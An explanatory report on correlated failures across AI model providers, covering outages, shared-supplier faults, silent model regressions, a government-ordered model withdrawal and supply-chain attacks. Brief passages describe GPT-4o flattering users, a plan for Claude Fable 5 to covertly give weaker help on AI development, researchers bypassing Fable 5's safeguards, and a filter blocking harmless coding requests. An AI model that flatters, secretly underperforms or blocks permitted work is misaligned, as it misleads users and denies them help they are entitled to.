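Researchers have to combine several kinds of public record to find out when two model providers failed at the same time. Providers post updates on a status page during a fault and sometimes publish a report afterward on what went wrong. Trackers such as Downdetector count complaints from users. All of these records contain errors large enough to create a false overlap between outages or hide a real one.

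A status page changes only when someone at the company decides to post. BTW Media reported that OpenAI opened an incident on its status page at 8:36 a.m. Pacific Time on 23 July 2026. In its post-mortem, OpenAI (2026) said the incident had begun at 7:44, 52 minutes earlier. Companies also differ in how much they post. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The registry lists 579 incidents for the Chinese model Kimi and 7 for Baidu, a gap that probably reflects reporting habits more than reliability.

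Wu found that 95% of model providers' status reports gave no cause. Post-mortems are more informative, but companies write them for few incidents. A post-mortem can also leave out the supplier's name, as OpenAI's did for the 23 July incident.

Users can report a fault that a company hasn't admitted, but they can't always tell a failed model from a failed network, and news of an outage may prompt more people to report one. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that users complained about Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026. Google had not confirmed an outage at the time of the report. None of these records reliably shows when a model keeps answering but has become worse.

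### How often failures would coincide by chance

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) is an early statistical study of model outages. Its dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), covers eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024, and comes entirely from the companies' own status pages. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI's services were also better isolated from each other than Anthropic's, so a fault in one was less likely to coincide with a fault in another. That comparison only concerns services from the same company, while a business choosing a backup needs to know how often two companies' services fail together.

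The table counts disruptions in Wu's registry that mattered to developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. The last column shows the hours of disruption divided by the roughly 16,000 hours the registry covers.

| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.5% |
| xAI (Grok) | 61 | 234 | 1.5% |
| Google (Gemini) | 37 | 218 | 1.4% |

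If Anthropic and OpenAI failed independently, both would have a disruption at the same time 5.2% × 5.5% = 0.29% of the time, or about 46 hours over the whole period (two hours a month). A retailer that uses Claude and keeps GPT as a backup should therefore expect some simultaneous disruptions even if the two companies share nothing.

The expected three-way overlap between disruptions at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is only about 41 minutes in 22 months. Given the average length of their disruptions, such an overlap would last a little over an hour and happen about once every three years. These estimates assume that faults are equally likely at any hour, but Chu and colleagues found strong weekly patterns. If all disruptions fell within the same half of the week's hours, chance alone would produce four times as much three-way overlap, and all three companies would be disrupted at once more than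 once a year. Companies that update their software during the same working day can fail together more often without sharing a supplier.

The percentages also differ from ordinary downtime because many disruptions affect only some models or users, and the table counts some hours twice if a provider's incidents overlap, as they may. Wu built the registry to study trading software and did not compare the actual overlap between providers with the overlap expected by chance. The registry is public, so other researchers could make that comparison.

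The causes in the registry are harder to use. Among developer disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a company's own software or configuration changes, 19% from too much demand, 15% from bugs and 14% from network routing. If only one in 20 of the 709 disruptions has a stated cause, 27% is about ten incidents. Companies may also be more willing to explain faults that someone else caused. The 27% figure therefore can't be used as a real value for the beta factor, the fraction of failures that are shared.

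Studies by engineers inside a company identify the causes of incidents more dependably than status pages do. Microsoft's *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in its generative AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Separate reviewers agreed closely on each incident's category. But studies like these classify incidents by what failed, which does not show whether a rival's service failed at the same time.

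Complaints suggest that disruptions have become more common. The network-testing company Ookla analysed 3.7 million reports that American users made to Downdetector, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. Four AI apps had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the increase may reflect growth in users, because a fast-growing service will pass ten times its median more easily towards the end of the period, even if each fault affects the same share of its users.

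### Faults traced to one supplier

A supplier's own account of a fault is better evidence of a common cause than matching outage times. Google, Amazon and Cloudflare each published such an account after a major outage in 2025, and OpenAI traced one of its longest outages of 2026 to a supplier.

| Date | What failed | How long | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud's system for checking API requests | Up to 2 h 40 min in the slowest region, longer for some products | Google's Vertex AI; Cloudflare's Workers AI |
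| 19–20 October 2025 | The address record of an Amazon database service in Virginia | Just under 3 h, with knock-on faults for over 14 h | Perplexity, among others |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's software for detecting bots | About 3 h for most traffic, nearly 6 h in all | ChatGPT and Claude |
| 23 July 2026 | Network routes at OpenAI's infrastructure provider | 6 h 42 min | ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Codex |

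Google had added new code to its checking system two weeks before the June outage. The code had a flaw that had no effect until Google entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed in every region. In the largest region, so many copies of the software restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on.

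The same fault reached Cloudflare's Workers AI, a service developers use to run models. Workers AI got its settings from a Cloudflare data store, and part of that store ran on Google's cloud. All requests to models on the service failed for nearly two and a half hours. A developer who chose Cloudflare to avoid Google would still have depended on Google through the data store.

Two automated programs at Amazon were updating the addresses that other software uses to find the database service. One was running late and applied an old plan just before the other deleted it, which left the address empty. Software in Virginia could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the address within three hours, but the system that starts new machines had built up a backlog and took most of the next day to recover.

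The Cloudflare case is the clearest common-cause failure of two competing model providers, since visitors reached both ChatGPT and Claude through Cloudflare's network. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, which crashed on machines across the network. Users could lose access without OpenAI or Anthropic making a mistake. The outage also blocked many people from Downdetector, one of the usual sources of outage records.

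According to OpenAI, on 23 July 2026 an infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended routine network maintenance to devices that carried traffic in and out of the provider's regions. The system removed network routes, and requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they relied on began to fail. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic to other regions at 8:49 a.m., about an hour after the trouble began. The provider reversed the change, and service began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Then the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic switched on in more regions and blocked legitimate requests. Service fully recovered at 2:26 p.m.

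During the outage, OpenAI's status page listed 12 API components, four Codex components and two ChatGPT components as affected, BTW Media reported. Every agent built on the affected parts of the API was exposed to the same network. The provider's other customers may have been exposed too, but OpenAI has not named the provider, so outsiders can't look up who they were.

Two days later the same three products failed again, for a total of 85 minutes over two episodes, and no outside company was involved. OpenAI had released a configuration that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. Engineers removed it, but an automated system put it back an hour and a half later. The two incidents would have looked much alike to an agent's developer until OpenAI published its post-mortems.

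### The outage of 3 September 2026

Supplier records are less clear for the best-known case. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had trouble within the same few hours. So did Cursor, another company's coding tool that offers Claude models. Times below are Pacific.

| Service | Start | End | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 or 6:26 | 9:16 | "An infrastructure issue" |
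| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 or 10:07 | Outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| Cursor, with Claude models | 7:17 | 9:31 | An upstream problem at Anthropic |
| ChatGPT and Codex, routing error | 7:43 | 8:17 | "A routing error" |
| ChatGPT and Codex, status-page incident | 7:58 | 9:55 | None in the updates |

The starting times differ partly because reporters used different records. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says Anthropic confirmed errors at 6:23. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), from Pulsetic, a monitoring company that copies updates from status pages, lists Anthropic's first update at 6:26. For OpenAI, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) used complaints on Downdetector, which began at about 7:30. ITPro wrote that all three companies reported disruption from about 6:30, although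 its timeline runs from 6:23 to 7:45. ITPro also put OpenAI's recovery at 9:15, 40 minutes earlier than Engadget did.

OpenAI's own account contains a bigger discrepancy. The company told reporters that a routing error began at 7:43 and that it had a fix in place within 34 minutes, by 8:17. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows a status-page incident lasting 1 hour 57 minutes. It opened during the routing error, and OpenAI did not report applying a mitigation until 8:50, more than half an hour after the reported fix. OpenAI may have been slow to update the page and then kept the incident open while it watched for further errors, or there may have been a second fault. Xinhua described the status-page incident as another period of errors, which favours a second fault, but the two periods overlapped by 19 minutes.

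OpenAI has since marked the incident "Write-up published", so there is a fuller account than the timed updates, and it may resolve the discrepancy. In their statements at the time, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, did not say which component failed.

The discrepancy affects the estimate of how long the three services were down together. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) calculates an overlap of 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery at 9:16. This assumes that ChatGPT had problems throughout. If the routing error was ChatGPT's only problem, the overlap was 34 minutes.

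Cursor's part in the event is better documented. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) reproduces updates in which Cursor blamed Anthropic and listed the same Claude models that Anthropic had. The cascade affected Cursor's code editor, command-line tool, automations and cloud agents for 2 hours 14 minutes. Cursor opened its incident 51 minutes after Anthropic's first update, so a tracker that compared only starting times might have treated the two incidents as unrelated.

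### Four explanations for the overlap

The strongest evidence for a shared site is SpaceXAI's apology to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage. Anthropic rents computing capacity there, partly to answer Claude users' requests. Google's lease was not due to start until October, so Anthropic is the most likely of the known tenants to have been affected. Claude and Grok also failed within seven minutes of each other, and Anthropic blamed its outage on infrastructure.

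Claude's outage is consistent with Anthropic losing one of several sites. Anthropic listed seven affected models and called the list exhaustive, so its other models apparently kept working. By 8:25 only two were still affected. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, which may have been because Anthropic moved work to machines elsewhere. But a fault in Anthropic's own software could have produced the same pattern, and Engadget noted that Anthropic had not said whether Memphis was involved. None of these accounts places OpenAI's machines in Memphis either, so a shared site would explain at most two of the three outages.

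A shared network or cloud could in principle explain all three. ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no downtime on their clouds that day. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally and that any report to the contrary was incorrect. This denial is firm evidence about Cloudflare, but the lack of reported downtime is weaker evidence about the other three companies, because a small regional fault may never appear on a public status page.

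OpenAI's "routing error" of 3 September could have been internal, as two other incidents were, rather than a network problem, because routing can also mean directing requests between a company's own programs. The faulty configuration of 25 July contained routing changes. In the other incident, OpenAI was making a routine software release when it accidentally removed a resource it needed for routing requests.

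ITPro also reported that users of the social network X suspected people shut out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT did fail after the others, but more than an hour later, which is a long delay if users switched at once. The added users may have overloaded it only once demand rose during the American morning. OpenAI blamed routing and did not mention demand. Extra traffic might still have exposed a routing fault or slowed the recovery, which would fit the errors that seem to have continued after 8:17. The theory remains a guess because nobody has published the number of requests OpenAI received that morning.

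The last possibility is coincidence. Wu's registry lists 303 Anthropic disruptions in about 16,000 hours, so the chance that an unrelated Claude disruption would begin within seven minutes of any particular Grok outage is about 1 in 225. But Grok had 61 disruptions, and people noticed this one because of the overlap. The chance that at least one of the 61 would coincide this closely with a Claude disruption is about one in four, and higher if both services tend to fail during working hours. A similar coincidence occurred during Cloudflare's outage in November 2025. Its status page, which it hosts outside its own network, happened to fail at the same time, and some engineers took this as a sign of an attack.

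The timing alone is therefore weak evidence. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is likely because SpaceXAI acknowledged a failure at a site Anthropic rents and said that it had affected partners. OpenAI's outage began later, and the company gave a different cause. The most probable explanation is that the Memphis outage disrupted both Grok and Claude, and that OpenAI had a separate fault, which users displaced from the other services may have made worse. If a post-mortem from Anthropic traced Claude's outage to Anthropic's own software, that would overturn the conclusion that the Memphis outage disrupted both Grok and Claude.

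### When a second provider helped

Ticong concluded from the overlap that switching models does little to help when several services fail at once, but this may be too pessimistic for agents. OpenAI named ChatGPT and Codex in its updates and its statement to reporters, and didn't mention the API. Claude's API was down, as were Grok's in both the eastern and western United States. Grok would have been useless as a backup for a retailer's agent that ran on Claude, but the agent could probably have used GPT through OpenAI's API all morning. Even if that API failed along with ChatGPT, GPT would have worked as a backup for about the first 77 minutes.

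Having a second provider gave less protection on 18 November 2025, because a person who left ChatGPT's website for Claude's was likely to see the same Cloudflare error. Notebookcheck (2026) wrote that two subscriptions help only if they "stand on different legs", and recommended keeping a small model that runs on one's own device. Such a model is less capable than the large cloud models but works offline. If a business's agent must look up orders or book couriers over the internet, a local model would replace only one of the parts that can fail.

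A backup also has to be ready before the outage. Ticong points out that software built for one company's API will not switch to another by itself unless a developer has programmed it to. The switch can fail because the backup lacks the right passwords or permissions, or because the conversation so far does not carry over. She suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking whether staff can still finish the task without an engineer's help. This test would reveal a broken handover, but not whether both models depend on the same network.

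Large providers do the same thing internally when they move traffic between regions, and one OpenAI outage left a more exact record. On 19 July 2026, cloud maintenance made one copy of an OpenAI database unavailable in one region, and the remaining copies could not handle the work. OpenAI found that its automatic failover did not move enough traffic elsewhere. Requests slowed and caches became less effective, which pushed more load onto other services. Protective software then began rejecting requests. The backup regions had enough capacity throughout, but engineers did not start redirecting traffic there by hand until 7:46 a.m., 38 minutes after the trouble began. Service was back to normal 19 minutes later.

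Moving traffic between regions worked less well four days later. OpenAI began doing so at 8:49 a.m., but its services started to recover only about two and a half hours later, around when the provider restored the routes. The maintenance had also disrupted traffic between regions, including the path to the backup. OpenAI's planned improvements included running critical services in more regions and testing how they perform when one fails.

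Indirect evidence suggests that not everyone switches smoothly to another provider when theirs fails. Wu studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when a new program appears. In hours when OpenAI had a disruption, 32% fewer new trading programs appeared than in comparable hours, with a margin of error from 6% to 52%. There should have been no fall if every programmer had moved smoothly to Claude or Gemini. Programs already running traded as usual, because they don't consult a language model while they trade.

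The finding is less certain than that figure makes it look. The blockchain doesn't record whether a programmer uses an AI tool, or which one. Wu found no clear fall when counting disruptions at all 17 model companies together, and on a second blockchain, Base, the number of people releasing new trading programs hardly changed during OpenAI's disruptions. The result does show that the effects of an outage can depend on when a business uses the model. A company that uses AI to write its software may lose a day's new work while its existing products keep running, whereas the retailer's agent stops answering at once.

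People can also act as a backup. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept most of the speed they had gained, apparently because they had learned from it. A business that has replaced its support staff with an agent no longer has this backup.

### Whether fleeing traffic overloads rivals

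Overload after a fault is well documented within single companies. It slowed Google's recovery in June 2025 and spread OpenAI's database trouble on 19 July 2026. In the incident with the missing routing resource, successful conversation requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and automatic retries of failed requests temporarily increased traffic. Agents that retry after every error add to this traffic, and thousands doing so at once can prolong the fault that stopped them. The flood protection that caused the second wave on 23 July may have mistaken returning traffic for an attack, though OpenAI did not say what triggered it.

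The only evidence of links between companies is the order of events on 3 September and the speculation about it. Excess demand accounts for 19% of the stated causes in Wu's registry, but the registry doesn't record where the demand came from. A provider can run short of machines because its own product has become popular.

Gateway companies could test the load-transfer theory because they can see where traffic goes when a provider fails. If load transfer matters, their records should show requests to a second provider rising within minutes of the first one's failure, followed by slower replies and more errors from the second provider. The increase should be larger when the failed provider had more customers. Status pages don't include these numbers, and the time of a company's first update can be almost an hour off, which is longer than a rush of automated traffic might take to arrive.

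## Model changes and withdrawals that reach every user at once

When a provider changes a model for the worse, requests from its customers' agents still succeed and the replies arrive on time, whereas an outage would produce error messages. A developer who notices a problem will usually look first at its own software.

Suppose the retailer's agent begins promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer. The retailer rewrote the agent's instructions on Monday and loaded a new returns policy on Tuesday, so it suspects those changes before it considers the model. A pharmacy that uses the same model finds that its agent has stopped mentioning side effects, and blames a new database. The symptoms are so different that the companies might not identify the model as the cause even if they talked to each other.

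### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched early use for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so some people used the faulty version for up to five days.

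The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. It didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

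Any company that judges its agent by customer ratings could make the same mistake, since a flattering agent may well earn better ratings. OpenAI had also tried the update on a few users first, so a gradual release helps only if someone measures the relevant behavior before the release expands. The account is good evidence of how quickly one change can reach a product's users, but weaker evidence about agents built on the API, because it concerns ChatGPT and mentions no harm to other companies' agents.

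### Faults behind an unchanged name

In August 2025, Claude's answers became worse although Anthropic had not retrained the model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Models | Main dates in 2025 | Customers using Amazon's or Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | At most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock, under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
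| Stray characters, such as Thai in English replies | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | No effect |
| A compiler flaw dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August to 5 September, later for Opus 3 | No effect |

The first fault initially misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If each request had been equally likely to be misdirected, an agent making three model calls per conversation would have had at least one misdirected call in 2% of conversations at first and 41% in the worst hour. The real figures were probably lower, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, which would have concentrated the misdirected calls in fewer conversations.

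Two agents running on Sonnet 4 could therefore have been affected very differently over the same month, depending on whether their developers used it through Anthropic or Amazon. An inventory that listed only the base model would not have shown this difference. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the second and third faults arose only on Google's. That variety kept the two faults from reaching everyone, but it also gave Anthropic more systems to keep equivalent. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), an engineer at Google DeepMind questions whether the flexibility is worth the harm to development speed and customers.

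Anthropic took about a month to find the first fault. Its status-page record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 5 August, and the company opened the incident in the first week of September. By then it had received many complaints, but they described different symptoms on different platforms. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to post-mortem passages reproduced in Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler flaw was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround had hidden the flaw since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

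A similar episode in 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that also affected a kit other developers use to build agents. Anthropic's API continued to work normally.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
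- On 26 March, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write less. Weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

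InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's account, though the account did not confirm all of them. A developer with enough detailed logs can therefore detect that an agent has changed, but can't tell from the logs whether the model, the kit or the developer's own work is responsible.

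Complaints alone are a poor guide to whether users share a common fault. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that its coding agent had been getting worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team found smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time rather than a single large cause. Some of those shifts came from new features.

Providers also sometimes weaken answers on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would deliberately give less effective help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it agreed to make the limit visible, as *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the next day. Until then, a developer who received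 a weakened answer could not tell it from an ordinary mistake.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

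Willison (2026) wrote a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The calls succeeded until just before 9:59 p.m., when the API returned an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable, with a recommendation to use Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who called the model directly had less than five hours' warning, even if they heard of the order as soon as it arrived, but the error message made the failure easy to recognise.

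The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, an order applying the same standard to every company could also have removed a retailer's backup model. But the order named only Anthropic's models, so a backup from a second provider would have worked.

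Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department imposed the controls by treating remote access to a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The law firm warns that other companies selling AI through the cloud could face the same treatment. On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day.

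Customers who bought the model through another company's cloud had avoided most of the 2025 faults, but they did not avoid this withdrawal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers waited slightly longer than Anthropic's direct customers to get Fable 5 back.

### What happened to products built on Fable 5

Few companies have described what the withdrawal did to their products. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June and kept the other Claude models running (GitHub, 2026). Business customers could use Fable 5 only if an administrator had switched it on, which probably limited how many depended on it.

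When Fable 5 was withdrawn, Cosmic, a company whose agents manage website content, moved every agent that used it to Opus 4.8. Tony Spiro (2026) reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that Cosmic's customers had no downtime and didn't need to do anything. The post promotes Cosmic's product and includes no measurements of whether the agents worked as well on Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless a customer switched them back. The withdrawal produced a clear error at the API, but a Cosmic customer who had missed the news would not have known that their agents had changed models.

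The strongest claim of harm comes from Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers. Legion sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its complaint, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had reason to describe the harm as severe, because it wanted the court to cancel the order. It also called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform" in the complaint, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion was still building the model into its products when it lost access. The documented loss is therefore mainly to development work, and there is little evidence that Legion's customers lost a working service.

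Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* concludes that the immediate effect was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. A model that thousands of companies had used for a year would have been much harder to replace in an evening. Gartner also warns against letting the vendor choose the backup, and recommends pausing any work that can't tolerate lower quality or changes in safety behaviour or tool use.

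Anthropic's error message and Cosmic's software both directed users to Opus 4.8. A withdrawal can make agents more alike when many developers switch to the same recommended replacement, because their agents then share its errors. No published figures show how many developers switched in June, or whether the extra traffic slowed Opus 4.8.

The withdrawal resembles the natural experiments that Hedden and Raghavan call for. But Fable 5 had been in use for only three days, which is too short for comparison, and there is no public list of the companies that used it.

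### What pinning a version protects against

Version pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of a general name that points to the newest version. It protects a developer from an update like the one to GPT-4o, as long as the provider keeps the old version running. Pinning also spreads out the change, because developers adopt the new version on different days, and those who switch later can learn from the problems others had.

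Pinning a model version doesn't stop the servers or filters around it from changing. In August 2025, requests that correctly named Sonnet 4 still reached the wrong servers. Fable 5 came back in July 2026 under the same name but with a stricter filter, so a developer who had pinned it in June would have had a different service without changing the setting. Anthropic said the filter would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and pass them to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users said the model had become worse.

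A pinned version also stops working when a supplier retires it. GitHub (2026) gave Copilot users 32 days' notice that it would remove six models on 1 September 2026, including two versions each of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. An intermediary like GitHub can remove a model on a different date than the model's provider does, so a developer may have to follow two timetables.

Replacements may not last long either. In March, GitHub (2026) recommended Claude Sonnet 4.6 to users of Claude Sonnet 4, which was due to leave Copilot on 6 May. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the six models on the September list, although individual subscribers on annual plans could keep it. A business that switched to Sonnet 4.6 at the May deadline would have had to change models again less than four months later.

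Advance notice of a retirement gives developers time to test a replacement, but it also means that those who pinned a version to avoid sudden changes must all leave it by the same day. GitHub recommends the same successor to all of them. Notice periods cover only planned retirements, so they gave no protection against the June order or against faults Anthropic didn't know about.

### How large a regression test has to be

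A regression test runs the same tasks before and after a change to check whether anything got worse. The retailer might keep 200 past conversations with known correct outcomes and run its agent on them every week.

If the agent normally gets 90% right and a changed model gets 87%, the retailer should expect six more failures in a run of 200 conversations. But the difference between two such runs typically varies by about six by chance, so the retailer couldn't tell whether the model had really got worse. To detect this drop four times out of five, while wrongly reporting a change in only one in 20 comparisons where nothing had changed, the retailer would need about 1,800 conversations in each run. This figure assumes the two runs are independent. Reusing the same conversations can reduce it, because hard cases tend to fail both times.

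Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a test of 200 single requests would have included one or two of them on average, and none one time in five. A weekly test can also miss a short fault entirely, such as Anthropic's instruction to write less, which was in place for four days in April 2026.

The test also has to measure the quality that changed. In July 2026, after a caching fault, the gateway software maker LiteLLM began running weekly test sessions against real Anthropic and Amazon services. The test fails if errors, delays, caching or spending move outside their usual range. Those measures are useful for a gateway, but all of them could have stayed normal while a model flattered its users.

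Providers can run far larger tests than most of their customers can, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to improve theirs. OpenAI said it would test for flattery and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when other results look good. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would continuously test quality on the systems that serve customers. Its tests still missed the Claude Code bug the following spring, partly because some Anthropic staff were using a different version from the public. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version.

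## Security incidents involving shared tools and shared websites

Attackers look for shared components because one stolen key or altered file can let them into many companies. In 2026, agents also began to use shared tools and websites in ways their developers had not intended.

### The keys one chat agent held

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To record those conversations, it needs access to each company's account with Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales and support records. Each company therefore gives Drift an access token, a digital key that works without a password. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held all of these tokens.

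Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a Salesloft product, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for more passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google at first thought the theft affected only Salesforce, but two days after its first report it advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as stolen, because the attackers had also read email in a few Google accounts. Salesloft's investigators later found that the attackers had first entered one of its systems in March.

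Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers claimed 760, but they had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to extort money. Both figures are better read as counts of companies exposed than of companies that lost data. For example, the identity company Okta found that someone had tried to use its token and failed, because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses.

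The attackers copied text from Cloudflare's customer support cases between 12 and 17 August, and Salesforce and Salesloft told the company on 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text and replaced them. Customers who had pasted passwords into a support request had to replace those too, although they may never have heard of Drift.

The language model behind Drift played no known part in the theft. A company that tested the agent's answers every day would have found nothing wrong with them.

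### A gateway with two altered versions

A gateway usually holds keys for several model providers, which makes it an attractive target. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases, which attackers had compromised a few days earlier. If so, the attack reached LiteLLM's users through two suppliers, and those users had no reason to know which scanner LiteLLM ran.

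Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, noticed the attack when his computer ran out of memory. Another program had automatically installed LiteLLM, and a mistake in the malicious code then overloaded the machine. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

FutureSearch counted about 47,000 downloads of the altered versions in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in about two and a half hours. The rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so the totals differ mostly because the two organizations had different estimates of how long the versions were available. As a precaution, LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed within a window of more than five hours.

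None of these figures measures how many companies were affected. An automated system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a single download may end up in a product with thousands of users. Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected, but it could know directly only about its own case.

Pinning, which means specifying exact software versions, gave better protection here than it does against changes to a model, because pinned software stays on the customer's own machine. LiteLLM said customers who ran its official packaged version were safe because that package pinned the software it installed.

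### Add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, lets anyone publish add-ons for the agent. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 add-ons in the registry and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. It linked 335 of those to one campaign. Two weeks later, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 add-ons, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824 (about 8%).

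Another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 add-ons from ClawHub and a similar site in early February. It confirmed 76 as malicious, or 2%, and found at least one critical security flaw in 13%. Many of these flaws were probably due to carelessness rather than malice. Snyk's and Koi's counts are not directly comparable, because Koi could count hundreds of near-identical listings once it had recognised the campaign behind them, while Snyk checked suspicious add-ons individually. ClawHub was also removing add-ons while both companies were counting.

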